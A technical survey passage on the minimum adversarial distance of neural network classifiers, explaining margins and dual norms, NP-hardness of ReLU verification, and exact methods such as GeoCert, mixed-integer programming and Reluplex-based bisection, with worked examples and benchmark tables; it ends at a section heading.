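# Minimum adversarial distance of a neural network: computing and bounding it by convex programming

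## The distance to the decision boundary and why it is hard to compute

The minimum adversarial distance of a correctly classified input is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel it. This is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the correct class and some other class have equal scores. Interest in it began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that a neural network can label an image correctly but mislabel an almost identical copy, called an adversarial example.

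This distance matters most when a network's output steers a machine. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for a collision avoidance system on unmanned aircraft and proved, for some inputs, that no disturbance up to a certain size changes the network's advice to the aircraft. Such a proof gives a lower bound on the distance, called a certificate or certified radius. The distance to any known adversarial example is an upper bound, called the attack bound. The exact distance lies between the two and is usually too hard to compute for large networks, so most methods solve an easier, convex problem whose solution is a certificate.

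### Scores, margins and norms

Each layer of a feed-forward network multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer except the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z). A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

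Take an input x0 whose correct class is c, and a rival class j. The margin function is the difference of their scores, f(x) = s_c(x) − s_j(x). It is positive while the answer is correct against that rival. The distance problem is then

minimise ‖x − x0‖ subject to f(x) = 0.

There is one such problem for each rival class, and the smallest of their values is the minimum adversarial distance. It is enough to consider points where f equals zero, not those where it is negative, because scores vary continuously. On the straight line from x0 to any misclassified point, the margin therefore reaches zero before the line ends. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) calls the minimum adversarial distance the "minimum adversarial distortion", and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) calls it the minimal adversarial perturbation.

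The distance depends on the norm used to measure the change to the input. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image, a small ℓ∞ change may alter every pixel slightly, while a small ℓ1 change may alter a few pixels a lot.

### The linear case

If the margin is itself a linear function, f(x) = w·x + b, the distance has a formula. A step δ away from x0 changes the margin by w·δ, so the step reaches the boundary when w·δ = −f(x0). What remains is to find how much a step of a given size can achieve. The largest value of w·δ over all steps with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of w; write it D(w). A step of size r therefore lowers the margin by at most r·D(w), and some step of that size lowers it by exactly this much. The margin first reaches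 zero at

distance = f(x0) / D(w),

the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of the ℓ2 norm is the ℓ2 norm again, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. (In general ℓp pairs with ℓq where 1/p + 1/q = 1.)

Suppose f(x) = 10 + 3x1 − 4x2 and x0 = (0,0). The margin is 10 and the gradient is (3, −4).

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the gradient | Distance | A nearest boundary point |
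| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 4 (largest entry) | 2.5 | (0, 2.5) |
| ℓ2 | 5 (length) | 2 | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 (sum of entries) | about 1.43 | (−1.43, 1.43) |

The ℓ2 row agrees with the explicit step −f(x)w/‖w‖² that the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives for a linear classifier. With several rival classes, the region where a linear classifier's prediction stays the same is a convex polyhedron, and each face is the boundary with a rival class. The smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary is the projection onto the nearest face. *DeepFool* (2015), by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, attacks a network by repeatedly linearizing it around the current point and projecting that point onto the nearest face of the resulting polyhedron.

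That procedure yields adversarial examples, and so attack bounds. Getting a certificate from the linear formula requires controlling how the gradient changes away from x0. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) does this for networks with smooth activation functions by replacing D(w) with a bound on how fast the margin can fall anywhere in a ball around the input. Dividing the margin by this rate gives a lower bound on the distance, provided the quotient is no larger than the ball's radius. The bound equals the distance for a linear classifier but can be far too small for a network, because one steep region sets the rate for the whole ball.

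### The example network

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units already shows what goes wrong. Let the correct class have the constant score 2, and let its only rival have the score max(0, x1+x2) + max(0, x1−x2). The margin function is

f(x) = 2 − max(0, x1+x2) − max(0, x1−x2),

and the input of interest is (0,0), where the margin is 2. Call this the example network. Its activation pattern, the record of which units are on and which are off, can take four values, and the margin is linear wherever the pattern is fixed.

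| Units on | Region | Margin in the region | Piece of the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both | −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | 2 − 2x1 | the segment from (1, −1) to (1, 1) |
| first only | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ −x1 | 2 − x1 − x2 | the ray from (1, 1) through (0, 2) |
| second only | x2 ≤ x1 and x2 ≤ −x1 | 2 − x1 + x2 | the ray from (1, −1) through (0, −2) |
| neither | x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 | 2 | none |

The boundary has a short vertical segment to the right of the origin. From the segment's two ends, it continues at 45 degrees to the upper left and lower left. Moving straight left from the origin never changes the network's answer. The point (1,0) lies on the vertical segment, so the distance from the origin to the boundary is at most 1 in each of the three norms. Proving that no boundary point is closer requires an argument that covers all four patterns.

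The linear formula cannot supply that argument, because both units receive zero at (0,0), so the margin has a kink there and no gradient. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* proves when the formula holds in a ReLU network. The formula gives the distance to the decision boundary as if the current linear piece continued forever. If this distance is smaller than the distance to the edge of the region where that piece is valid, it is exact. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a lower bound on the true distance. At the input (0.9, 0) of the example network, the margin is 0.2 and the gradient is (−2, 0), so the formula gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.1. The edge of the region is about 0.64 away, so 0.1 is the true distance. At (0,0) the edge is at distance zero, so the theorem gives only a lower bound of zero. In a network with thousands of units, some edge is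 nearly always close by.

### "How far?" and "is it safe within ε?"

Much of the literature fixes a radius ε and tests whether any input within ε of x0 brings the margin down to zero, instead of solving the distance problem directly. This means minimising f(x) subject to ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε and checking whether the minimum is positive. The network then appears in the objective instead of the constraint. This often helps in practice, because a ball of known size also limits the values that can enter each unit, and many relaxations need such limits before they can be constructed.

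Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, define the distance as the largest radius that is safe in this sense and prove that it equals the size of the smallest successful attack. (Their margin has the opposite sign, negative when the network's answer is correct.) So an answer to the fixed-radius question bounds the distance. A proof of safety at ε means the distance is at least ε, and a counterexample at ε means it is at most ε.

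Safety at one radius implies safety at every smaller radius, so bisection can locate the distance. In the linear example above, with the ℓ∞ norm, suppose we know only that the distance lies between 0 and 4. Radius 2 is unsafe, 1 is safe, 1.5 is unsafe and 1.25 is safe. After these four checks, the distance lies between 1.25 and 1.5, and the true value is about 1.43. Each further check halves the interval.

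Computing the distance by searching over ε requires a method that can always decide whether an adversarial example exists within ε. Fast methods either prove that none exists or fail to prove it, and a failed proof puts no upper limit on the distance. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) runs the same search with a fast method, raising ε after each success and lowering it after each failure. The result is the largest radius the method proved safe, which may be well short of the distance.

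### Convex problems and lower bounds

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a function is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph never goes below the graph. A convex programme minimises a convex function over a convex set. Any local minimum is also a global one, so a solver that can no longer improve its answer has found the best one. The simplest kind is the linear programme, which has a linear objective and linear inequalities and can be solved in polynomial time.

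The distance problem has a convex objective, since every norm is convex, but its constraint set, the decision boundary, is not convex. In the example network, (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) both lie on the boundary, but their midpoint, (−1, 0), has margin 2 and so does not. An algorithm that moves along the boundary can therefore stop at a point that is only the nearest in its neighbourhood.

A relaxation enlarges the feasible set until the problem becomes easy to solve. Every feasible point of the original problem remains feasible, so the minimum can fall but cannot rise. For the distance problem, the relaxed minimum is therefore at most the true distance. For the fixed-radius problem, it is at most the true minimum margin, so if the relaxed value is positive, the ball is safe, and otherwise the result is inconclusive. In both problems, the relaxation can underestimate robustness but never overestimate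 it, so a robust input may fail to get a certificate.

How much a relaxation loses depends on what it relaxes. The most direct option for the example network is to replace the boundary with the smallest convex set that contains it. That set includes (−1, 0), as just shown, and (1, 0), which is on the wall, so it also includes their midpoint, the origin. The relaxed distance is therefore zero, which is a valid but uninformative lower bound. Useful relaxations relax the relation between the input and output of the network's units, and most do this within a ball of fixed radius.

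Weak duality is the other source of lower bounds. It replaces the constraint f(x) = 0 with a term λf(x) in the objective and minimises ‖x − x0‖ + λf(x) over all x. For any multiplier λ, the minimum is at most the true distance, because the nearest boundary point has f = 0 and the objective there equals the distance. In the linear case, with x = x0 + δ, the objective is ‖δ‖ + λf(x0) + λw·δ, and the last term is at least −λD(w)‖δ‖. For λ between zero and 1/D(w), the minimum is therefore at δ = 0, and the bound is λf(x0). The largest λ in that range gives the exact distance, f(x0)/D(w). With the numbers used earlier and the ℓ2 norm, λ = 1/5 gives the exact distance of 2, and λ = 1/10 gives a correct but weaker bound of 1.

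The dual problem finds the best lower bound over all admissible Lagrange multipliers, and the duality gap is the difference between this bound and the true distance. Convex problems have no gap under mild conditions, but a gap should generally be expected for a neural network. Any admissible multiplier still gives a valid bound, so a solver can stop early and return a certificate, provided that it has solved the inner minimisation exactly or underestimated its value.

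### Why nobody expects a fast exact method

The obvious exact method for a ReLU network is to solve a linear programme for each combination of units being on or off. With n units there are up to 2^n combinations. The aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues had 300 ReLU units each, so each has up to about 10^90 combinations. Their solver avoids most of these cases by splitting on a unit only when it has to, but Weng and colleagues note that verifying a network of this size around a single input can still take a few hours.

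Probably no method can avoid the blow-up in every case, because Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifying here means deciding whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies given linear constraints. A proposed solution to a problem in NP is quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class because a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

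Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, in a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which is true when at least one of its three literals (true-or-false variables or their negations) is true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3), where the q's are the values of the three literals. This equals 1 if any of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum over the clauses therefore equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment makes every clause true.

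The weak point is that real inputs need not be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit to force each input close to one of the two values. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed that this circuit does not work, since it accepts every input between 0 and 1. They also found a gap in the argument that the problem lies in NP, which did not limit how many digits a solution might need. They repaired both flaws, and the theorem stands. Their replacement circuit computes |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1.

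They then proved that hardness sets in for a single hidden layer and a single output. That version translates directly into a distance. For a formula with n variables, take the margin

f(x) = n/2 − (sum over variables of |xi − 1/2|) + (sum over clauses of max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)),

and start from the point whose coordinates are all 1/2, where f = n/2. Within ℓ∞ distance 1/2 of that point, every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and f cannot be negative. It reaches zero only at a corner of the cube where no clause fails; at any other corner it equals the number of failed clauses. So the minimum adversarial distance is exactly 1/2 if the formula has a solution and more than 1/2 if it has none. Anyone who could always compute such distances quickly could solve 3-SAT quickly.

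The difficulty comes from deciding which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once that is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear programme, and Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes only polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound. But the problem remains NP-hard even when every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

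The ℓ1 distance is hard to approximate as well as to compute exactly. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate it within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons. Their abstract gives the factor as 0.99 ln n, which is about 9 for n = 10,000. The result therefore rules out a fast method that always comes within, say, a factor of two.

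The proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. Each set becomes one input of the network, and all inputs start at zero. The output becomes positive, which here means a wrong answer, only if every element belongs to some set whose input exceeds 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of sets. For example, covering the elements 1, 2 and 3 with sets chosen from {1,2}, {2,3} and {3} takes two sets, so the smallest attack raises two inputs just past 2/3, for a total ℓ1 distance of just over 4/3. The minimum adversarial distance is thus proportional to the size of the smallest cover, and the ln n barrier had already been proved for set cover.

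The result covers only the ℓ1 norm. In the proof, n is the number of elements in the universe, and each maximum or minimum of many numbers is treated as a single node. Building those nodes out of ReLUs takes more units, so if n counted ReLUs, the constant in front of the logarithm would be smaller, though the growth would still be logarithmic. The result is also worst-case. On small networks where a comparison was possible, Weng and colleagues' own fast bounds came within a factor of two to three of the exact distance.

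Soltanalian (2026) argues in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that slightly perturbing a network's weights at random does not remove the worst-case difficulty. This counts against explaining the gap between worst case and practice by supposing that hard networks need precisely set weights. The argument uses smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks the instance, every number in it is slightly perturbed at random, and the running time is averaged over the perturbations. Smoothed analysis explains why the simplex algorithm for linear programmes is fast in practice despite its very slow worst cases. For exact verification, however, if every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005, for weights between −1 and 1), no verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial for every starting network. The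 result assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP but equally standard.

The argument makes the difference between "safe" and "unsafe" large. It is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian turns a formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer whose maximum output over the unit box is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. This maximum is at least m/60 above a common threshold for satisfiable formulas and at least m/60 below it for the others. The noise also adds up as the network grows, but it shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average, roughly half of that margin, and it changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

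This is a single-author technical report whose acknowledgements credit language-model tools with a substantial part in exploring the proof and drafting the text, so it deserves a little more caution than the older theorems. Soltanalian states the limits of the result. The noise level is tiny, the input box and the threshold receive no noise, and an adversary still chooses the starting network. The theorem does not cover networks trained on real data. It also does not rule out fast exact algorithms for networks with a fixed number of inputs, or for those in which only a few units can switch between on and off inside the ball.

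## Exact distances for ReLU networks

The distance problem has a formula when the margin is linear, and a ReLU network is linear on each activation pattern. Every exact method for these networks uses this linearity. The number of patterns makes the problem hard, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid working through all of them.

### One convex problem for each pattern

Fix an activation pattern. For each hidden layer k, let S_k be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For inputs with this pattern, applying the ReLUs of layer k is the same as multiplying by S_k. The values that enter layer k are therefore a linear function V_k x + a_k of the network's input. If W_k and b_k are the weights and biases of layer k, then V_1 = W_1, a_1 = b_1, and

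V_(k+1) = W_(k+1) S_k V_k,  a_(k+1) = W_(k+1) S_k a_k + b_(k+1).

One pass through the network computes all of these. The pattern holds where every "on" unit receives at least zero and every "off" unit receives at most zero. Each condition is a linear inequality in x, so the inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. It has at most one side per hidden unit.

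Inside the polytope the margin is some linear function v·x + a, and the nearest boundary point solves

minimise ‖x − x0‖ subject to v·x + a = 0 and the inequalities of the pattern.

This is a linear programme for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. For the ℓ2 norm it is a quadratic programme, which solvers also handle quickly. Every input lies in at least one of the polytopes, so the smallest value over all patterns is the exact distance. Patterns that no boundary point satisfies are excluded from this minimum.

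The example network has four patterns, and from the origin they give:

| Units on | Nearest boundary point in ℓ2 | ℓ2 value | ℓ∞ value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| first only | (1, 1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |
| second only | (1, −1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |
| neither | none | – | – |

The minimum adversarial distance at (0,0) is therefore 1 in the ℓ2 norm, and (1,0) is the only nearest point. The distance is also 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, but there three patterns attain this minimum and every point on the vertical segment is a nearest point.

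Many of the 2^n conceivable activation patterns of n hidden units do not occur at any input. If the network has two inputs and a single hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a line, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 regions. For 100 units that is at most 5,051 regions, compared with about 10^30 conceivable patterns. However, the number of regions grows steeply with the number of inputs, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs.

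### The one-region test

The alternative to enumeration that takes the least computation is to examine only the region that contains x0. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein compare the distance from x0 to the edge of this region with the distance from x0 to the decision boundary of the local linear classifier. If a hidden unit's input is v·x + a inside the region, the distance from x0 to the hyperplane where the unit switches is |v·x0 + a| divided by the dual norm of v. The distance to the region's edge is the smallest of these values over all hidden units. As before, the smaller of the edge and boundary distances is a lower bound, and it is exact if it is the distance to the boundary.

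At the input (0.6, 0) of the example network, both units receive 0.6 and have weight vectors of length √2, so the edge of the linear region is 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42 away in the ℓ2 norm. The margin is 0.8 and its gradient has length 2, so the local boundary is 0.8/2 = 0.40 away. Since 0.40 is less than 0.42, it is the exact distance.

At (0.2, 0) the edge is about 0.14 away and the local boundary is 0.8 away, so the test yields a lower bound of 0.14. The true distance is 0.8, but a calculation confined to one region cannot rule out a nearer boundary point beyond the edge. Moving from (0.2, 0) to (0.6, 0), the test becomes exact at x1 ≈ 0.59. The result also depends on the norm. In ℓ∞ the edge is 0.3 away from (0.6, 0) and the local boundary is still 0.4 away, so the test yields a lower bound of 0.3 instead of the exact distance.

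Networks with ordinary training rarely pass this test. Croce and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and obtained exact ℓ2 distances for 0.02% of the test images in MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.37% in Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 1.12% in a dataset of German traffic signs. The share was zero on all three datasets for their convolutional networks. A training method that enlarges the linear regions raised the share to over 99% on the traffic signs, but only to about 11% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.2% on MNIST.

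Where the test succeeds, the exact distance provides a way to evaluate attacks. For one traffic-sign network, Croce and colleagues obtained exact distances for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. They compared these with the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a close adversarial example by gradient descent. The attack's example was at least 10% farther away than the nearest one on 2,330 images, and at least 20% farther on 1,145. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while the exact method took 1,701.

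When the test fails, the search can continue across the nearest edge. Only one unit changes state there, which makes the new region's linear functions easy to recompute. Croce and colleagues did this for at most five neighbouring regions. On an MNIST network trained to have large regions, the mean lower bound rose from 0.22 to 0.29, still far below the attack's upper bound of 1.69.

### GeoCert

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, remove the limit on the number of regions. Their algorithm, GeoCert, keeps a queue of region faces ordered by distance from x0. It starts with the faces of the region that contains x0, including any piece of the decision boundary there. At each step, GeoCert removes the nearest face from the queue. If that face belongs to the decision boundary, its distance is the minimum adversarial distance and the search stops. Otherwise,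 the algorithm crosses the face and adds the faces of the region behind it to the queue.

GeoCert's answer is exact because of the order in which it searches. The straight line from x0 to the nearest boundary point crosses only faces that are no farther away than that point, so GeoCert opens every region along the line before it can stop at a more distant boundary face. Jordan and colleagues also prove that the regions fit together along whole faces. Each face therefore separates at most two regions, and crossing it switches exactly one unit, except when the weights happen to line up in a special way.

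The distance to the nearest face in the queue is a valid lower bound at every stage. In the example network, when the search starts from (0.2, 0), the queue first holds two edges at distance 0.14 and the vertical boundary segment at 0.8. Crossing the two edges adds the two slanted rays of the boundary, both about 1.28 away, and two edges of the region where neither unit is on, both 0.2 away. Crossing these last two edges adds no new faces, so the nearest remaining face is the vertical segment. The lower bound has risen from 0.14 to 0.2 to the exact 0.8, and the algorithm has opened all four regions.

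Ordering the faces differently can avoid much of this work. Let L be an upper limit on how fast the margin can fall per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant). A route to the boundary through a point y has length at least ‖y − x0‖ + f(y)/L, because the margin f(y) still has to fall to zero. GeoCert can order the faces by this quantity and still return the exact distance. In the example network, L is 2 for the ℓ2 norm. From (0.2, 0), the smallest value on either inner edge is 1.0 and the value on the vertical segment is 0.8, so the search ends after one region. The starting point alone gives the lower bound f(x0)/L = 0.8. In larger networks, L is only an upper estimate of the true constant, so the starting bound is weaker.

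Any known adversarial example also shortens the search. Its distance U from the input is an upper bound on the minimum distance, so the search can skip faces outside the ball of radius U around the input. Units that cannot switch between active and inactive inside this ball contribute no faces to the search.

### Mixed-integer programming

GeoCert visits regions one at a time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) instead puts all the patterns into a single optimisation problem, with some variables restricted to integers, and uses a commercial solver for the search.

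Suppose a unit receives z and outputs y = max(0, z), and that its pre-activation bounds are l and u, so that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input under consideration. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable. The programme then gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, so y ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. With a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, so y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. The variable a therefore indicates whether the unit is on. A stable unit needs no such variable, because y = z always holds if l ≥ 0 and y = 0 always holds if u ≤ 0.

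The program minimizes the size of the change to the input. For the ℓ∞ norm, the objective is one extra variable constrained to be at least the absolute change in each coordinate. The ℓ1 norm needs one extra variable per coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm makes the objective quadratic. None of the three adds integer variables.

For the example network and the ℓ∞ norm, the programme minimises ε subject to −ε ≤ x1 ≤ ε, −ε ≤ x2 ≤ ε and y1 + y2 = 2, where y1 and y2 are the outputs of units that receive x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The point (1,0) is on the boundary, so the minimum ε is at most 1, and the inputs to both units can be bounded by −2 and 2.

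The solver first allows the a's to be fractions. At a = 1/2, a unit that receives 0 may output as much as 1 instead of 0. Two such outputs reduce the margin at the origin to zero, so the first lower bound on the distance is zero. The solver then fixes a for the first unit. The bound rises to 1 with a = 0 but only to 0.5 with a = 1, so the lower bound on the distance is now 0.5. In the a = 1 case, fixing a for the second unit to either 0 or 1 raises the bound to 1, which is the exact distance.

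### The role of the pre-activation bounds

Loose bounds weaken each of these steps. With bounds of −10 and 10, the same unit at a = 1/2 could output 5 instead of 1, and the solver would have to fix more variables before its lower bound started to rise. Tight bounds may also show that a unit is stable, so its variable can be removed.

Tjeng and colleagues compute the bounds in two ways. Interval arithmetic uses the range of each unit in one layer to calculate the smallest and largest inputs each unit in the next layer could receive, as if the units varied independently. The second method solves linear programmes over all the earlier layers, with each binary variable a allowed to take any value from 0 to 1. It is slower but accounts for some of the dependence between units.

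In the example network, each unit's output ranges from 0 to 2 over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 on the margin. No input attains this bound, because the first unit reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). The linear programme gives a tighter lower bound of −1, and the true minimum is 0.

The program runs interval arithmetic first, then solves linear programmes only for units whose state is still undecided. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much each technique contributed by removing them one at a time while checking MNIST images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, using a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs.

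| Version of the method | Mean time per image |
| --- | --- |
| complete | 3.5 s |
| linear programmes for every bound, without interval arithmetic first | 7.8 s |
| bounds over all valid images instead of the ball | 58 s |
| one symmetric bound (−M, M) in place of l and u | 4,598 s |

The last row matters for comparisons with earlier work because three of the four previous mixed-integer verifiers discussed in the paper used symmetric bounds. These timings are for the fixed-radius question. The distance problem does not specify a ball, so the bounds must hold either for all valid images or for a ball whose radius comes from an attack.

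### Network sizes

The number of unstable units has more influence on the running time than the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues report these averages for the fixed-radius question in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Network | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
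| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| MNIST, larger convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples, and certified training means training to improve a proven bound. The first two networks have the same architecture, but the second takes almost forty times as long. The residual network, which classifies small colour photographs, mislabels 73% of its unperturbed test images. There was probably little to prove for most of them, which may be why this network looks like an exception.

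For the first network, the solver determined for every MNIST test image whether an adversarial example existed within radius 0.1. Exactly 4.38% of the images were misclassified or had such an example. Previously, this share was known only to be between 4.11%, from a strong gradient attack, and 5.82%, from the best proof.

Sizes like these do not carry over to computing the distance itself. Most units are stable in a small ball, but finding the distance requires extending the ball until it touches the decision boundary. In the table's first network, trained for a radius of 0.1, the number of possibly unstable units rose sharply once the radius passed 0.102. Finding the distance for an input that is safe at 0.1 requires searching that harder range.

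Tjeng and colleagues therefore computed distances for much smaller networks, with two or three hidden layers of 20 units each. They averaged their results over 100 MNIST images, and in the ℓ∞ norm their method was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues. Under ℓ∞, the best of the fast certified lower bounds was less than half the exact distance, and the gap widened with depth.

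Jordan and colleagues ran the mixed-integer method and GeoCert on two networks that tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. Both methods ran to completion on 1,000 images and returned the same mean distances, as exact methods should. The last column shows Fast-Lip, one of the fast lower bounds of Weng and colleagues.

| Hidden layers | Norm | Mean exact distance | GeoCert | Mixed-integer | Fast-Lip bound |
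| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 50, 10 | ℓ∞ | 0.175 | 1.5 s | 0.8 s | 0.092 |
| 10, 50, 10 | ℓ2 | 1.414 | 2.8 s | 2.0 s | 0.905 |
| 20, 20 | ℓ∞ | 0.190 | 4.9 s | 0.8 s | 0.116 |
| 20, 20 | ℓ2 | 1.533 | 7.0 s | 4.5 s | 1.124 |

The mixed-integer method was faster in every row, but always by less than a factor of ten. Both methods took at least as long on the network with 40 hidden units as on the one with 70.

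GeoCert has the advantage over the mixed-integer method when both run out of time. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, neither finished within five minutes, and GeoCert's lower bound was larger on all five images that Jordan and colleagues list. On one image, GeoCert proved a lower bound of 2.25, compared with 2.0 for the mixed-integer method and 1.78 for Fast-Lip. The comparison somewhat favours GeoCert, because the mixed-integer method tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling each time. Its result of 2.0 means that it proved 2 but not 4, so a finer grid might have given a better bound.

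The ℓ2 norm is harder than ℓ∞ for mixed-integer solvers. When Croce and colleagues applied the method of Tjeng and colleagues to networks with 1,024 or more hidden units, it worked for ℓ∞, at least on networks trained for robustness. For ℓ2, it hit the 120-second time limit on almost every image, and they left those results out.

### From yes/no answers to distances

Reluplex belongs to another family of exact methods, satisfiability solvers extended with arithmetic (SMT solvers). It only decides whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, so finding the minimum distance requires bisection over the radius.

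Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex in this way. Their search interval ran from zero to the distance of an example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, and they stopped once it was shorter than 0.001. From a starting distance of 0.042, this takes about six Reluplex calls. They started from the attack's example rather than an arbitrary misclassified image because a smaller starting distance means fewer of these slow calls.

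Reluplex handled only the ℓ∞ norm at the time. Writing the absolute value as a ReLU, |t| = max(0, 2t) − t, extended it to ℓ1 distances, but this added one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to a network that had fewer than 100 hidden units.

The experiment ran one search for each of the nine wrong labels on 10 MNIST images, making 90 searches per network and norm. One network had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training.

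| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Mean attack distance | Mean closest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

The distances are means over only the searches that finished. For the ordinary network, the mean ℓ∞ attack distance was 0.063 over all 90 searches but 0.042 over the 38 that finished, so the solver tended to finish when an adversarial example was close. To compare the two networks fairly, Carlini and colleagues used the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished on both. Adversarial training increased the mean distance in these searches from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, but the distance was smaller in 7 of the 35 cases.

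Their results for the attack broadly agree with those on traffic signs. The attack's ℓ∞ examples were on average about 12% farther away than the closest ones. In many cases the closest example was 30% or 40% nearer than the attack's, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum.

The method works with any complete verifier, meaning one that always reaches a yes or no given enough time. Tjeng and colleagues point out that their own fixed-radius verifier can be used. If a call times out, the interval is still valid, because its lower end remains a certificate and its upper end an attack bound. The drawback, as Jordan and colleagues observe, is that the usual procedure starts each call from scratch and cannot reuse the work of earlier ones.

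### A machine-written formulation

The constraints of Tjeng and colleagues are one of many ways to formulate the problem, and solving time can differ greatly between formulations. In *FormuEvo*, Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for faster ones. The model writes candidate formulations as programs, which are timed in a solver on small instances. It then combines and revises the fastest, using the solver's statistics. Most of the test problems are classics such as the travelling salesman problem, but one is the minimum adversarial distance, with the formulation of Tjeng and colleagues as the baseline.

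On 100 held-out instances, for networks with layer sizes 40, 160 and 20, the geometric mean solving time fell from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds. The solver finished 86 instances within ten minutes, up from 71. However, the networks are small, and 14 instances still ran out of time.

A faster formulation must also be correct to be useful here. Yuan and colleagues reject candidates whose answers differ from the known optimal value on the instances they run, but this test does not prove equivalence for every network. An extra constraint could exclude the closest adversarial example of some other network, and the solver would then report a distance that is too large. Before anyone relies on such distances as certificates, a person or a proof checker would have to verify that the new constraints admit every input the network admits.

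## Linear relaxations and the largest radius they certify

The mixed-integer programme of Tjeng and colleagues becomes a linear programme if its 0-or-1 variables can take any value from 0 to 1. Most fast certificates for ReLU networks come from solving this linear programme or from a bound on its optimal value that is faster to compute.

### Intervals alone

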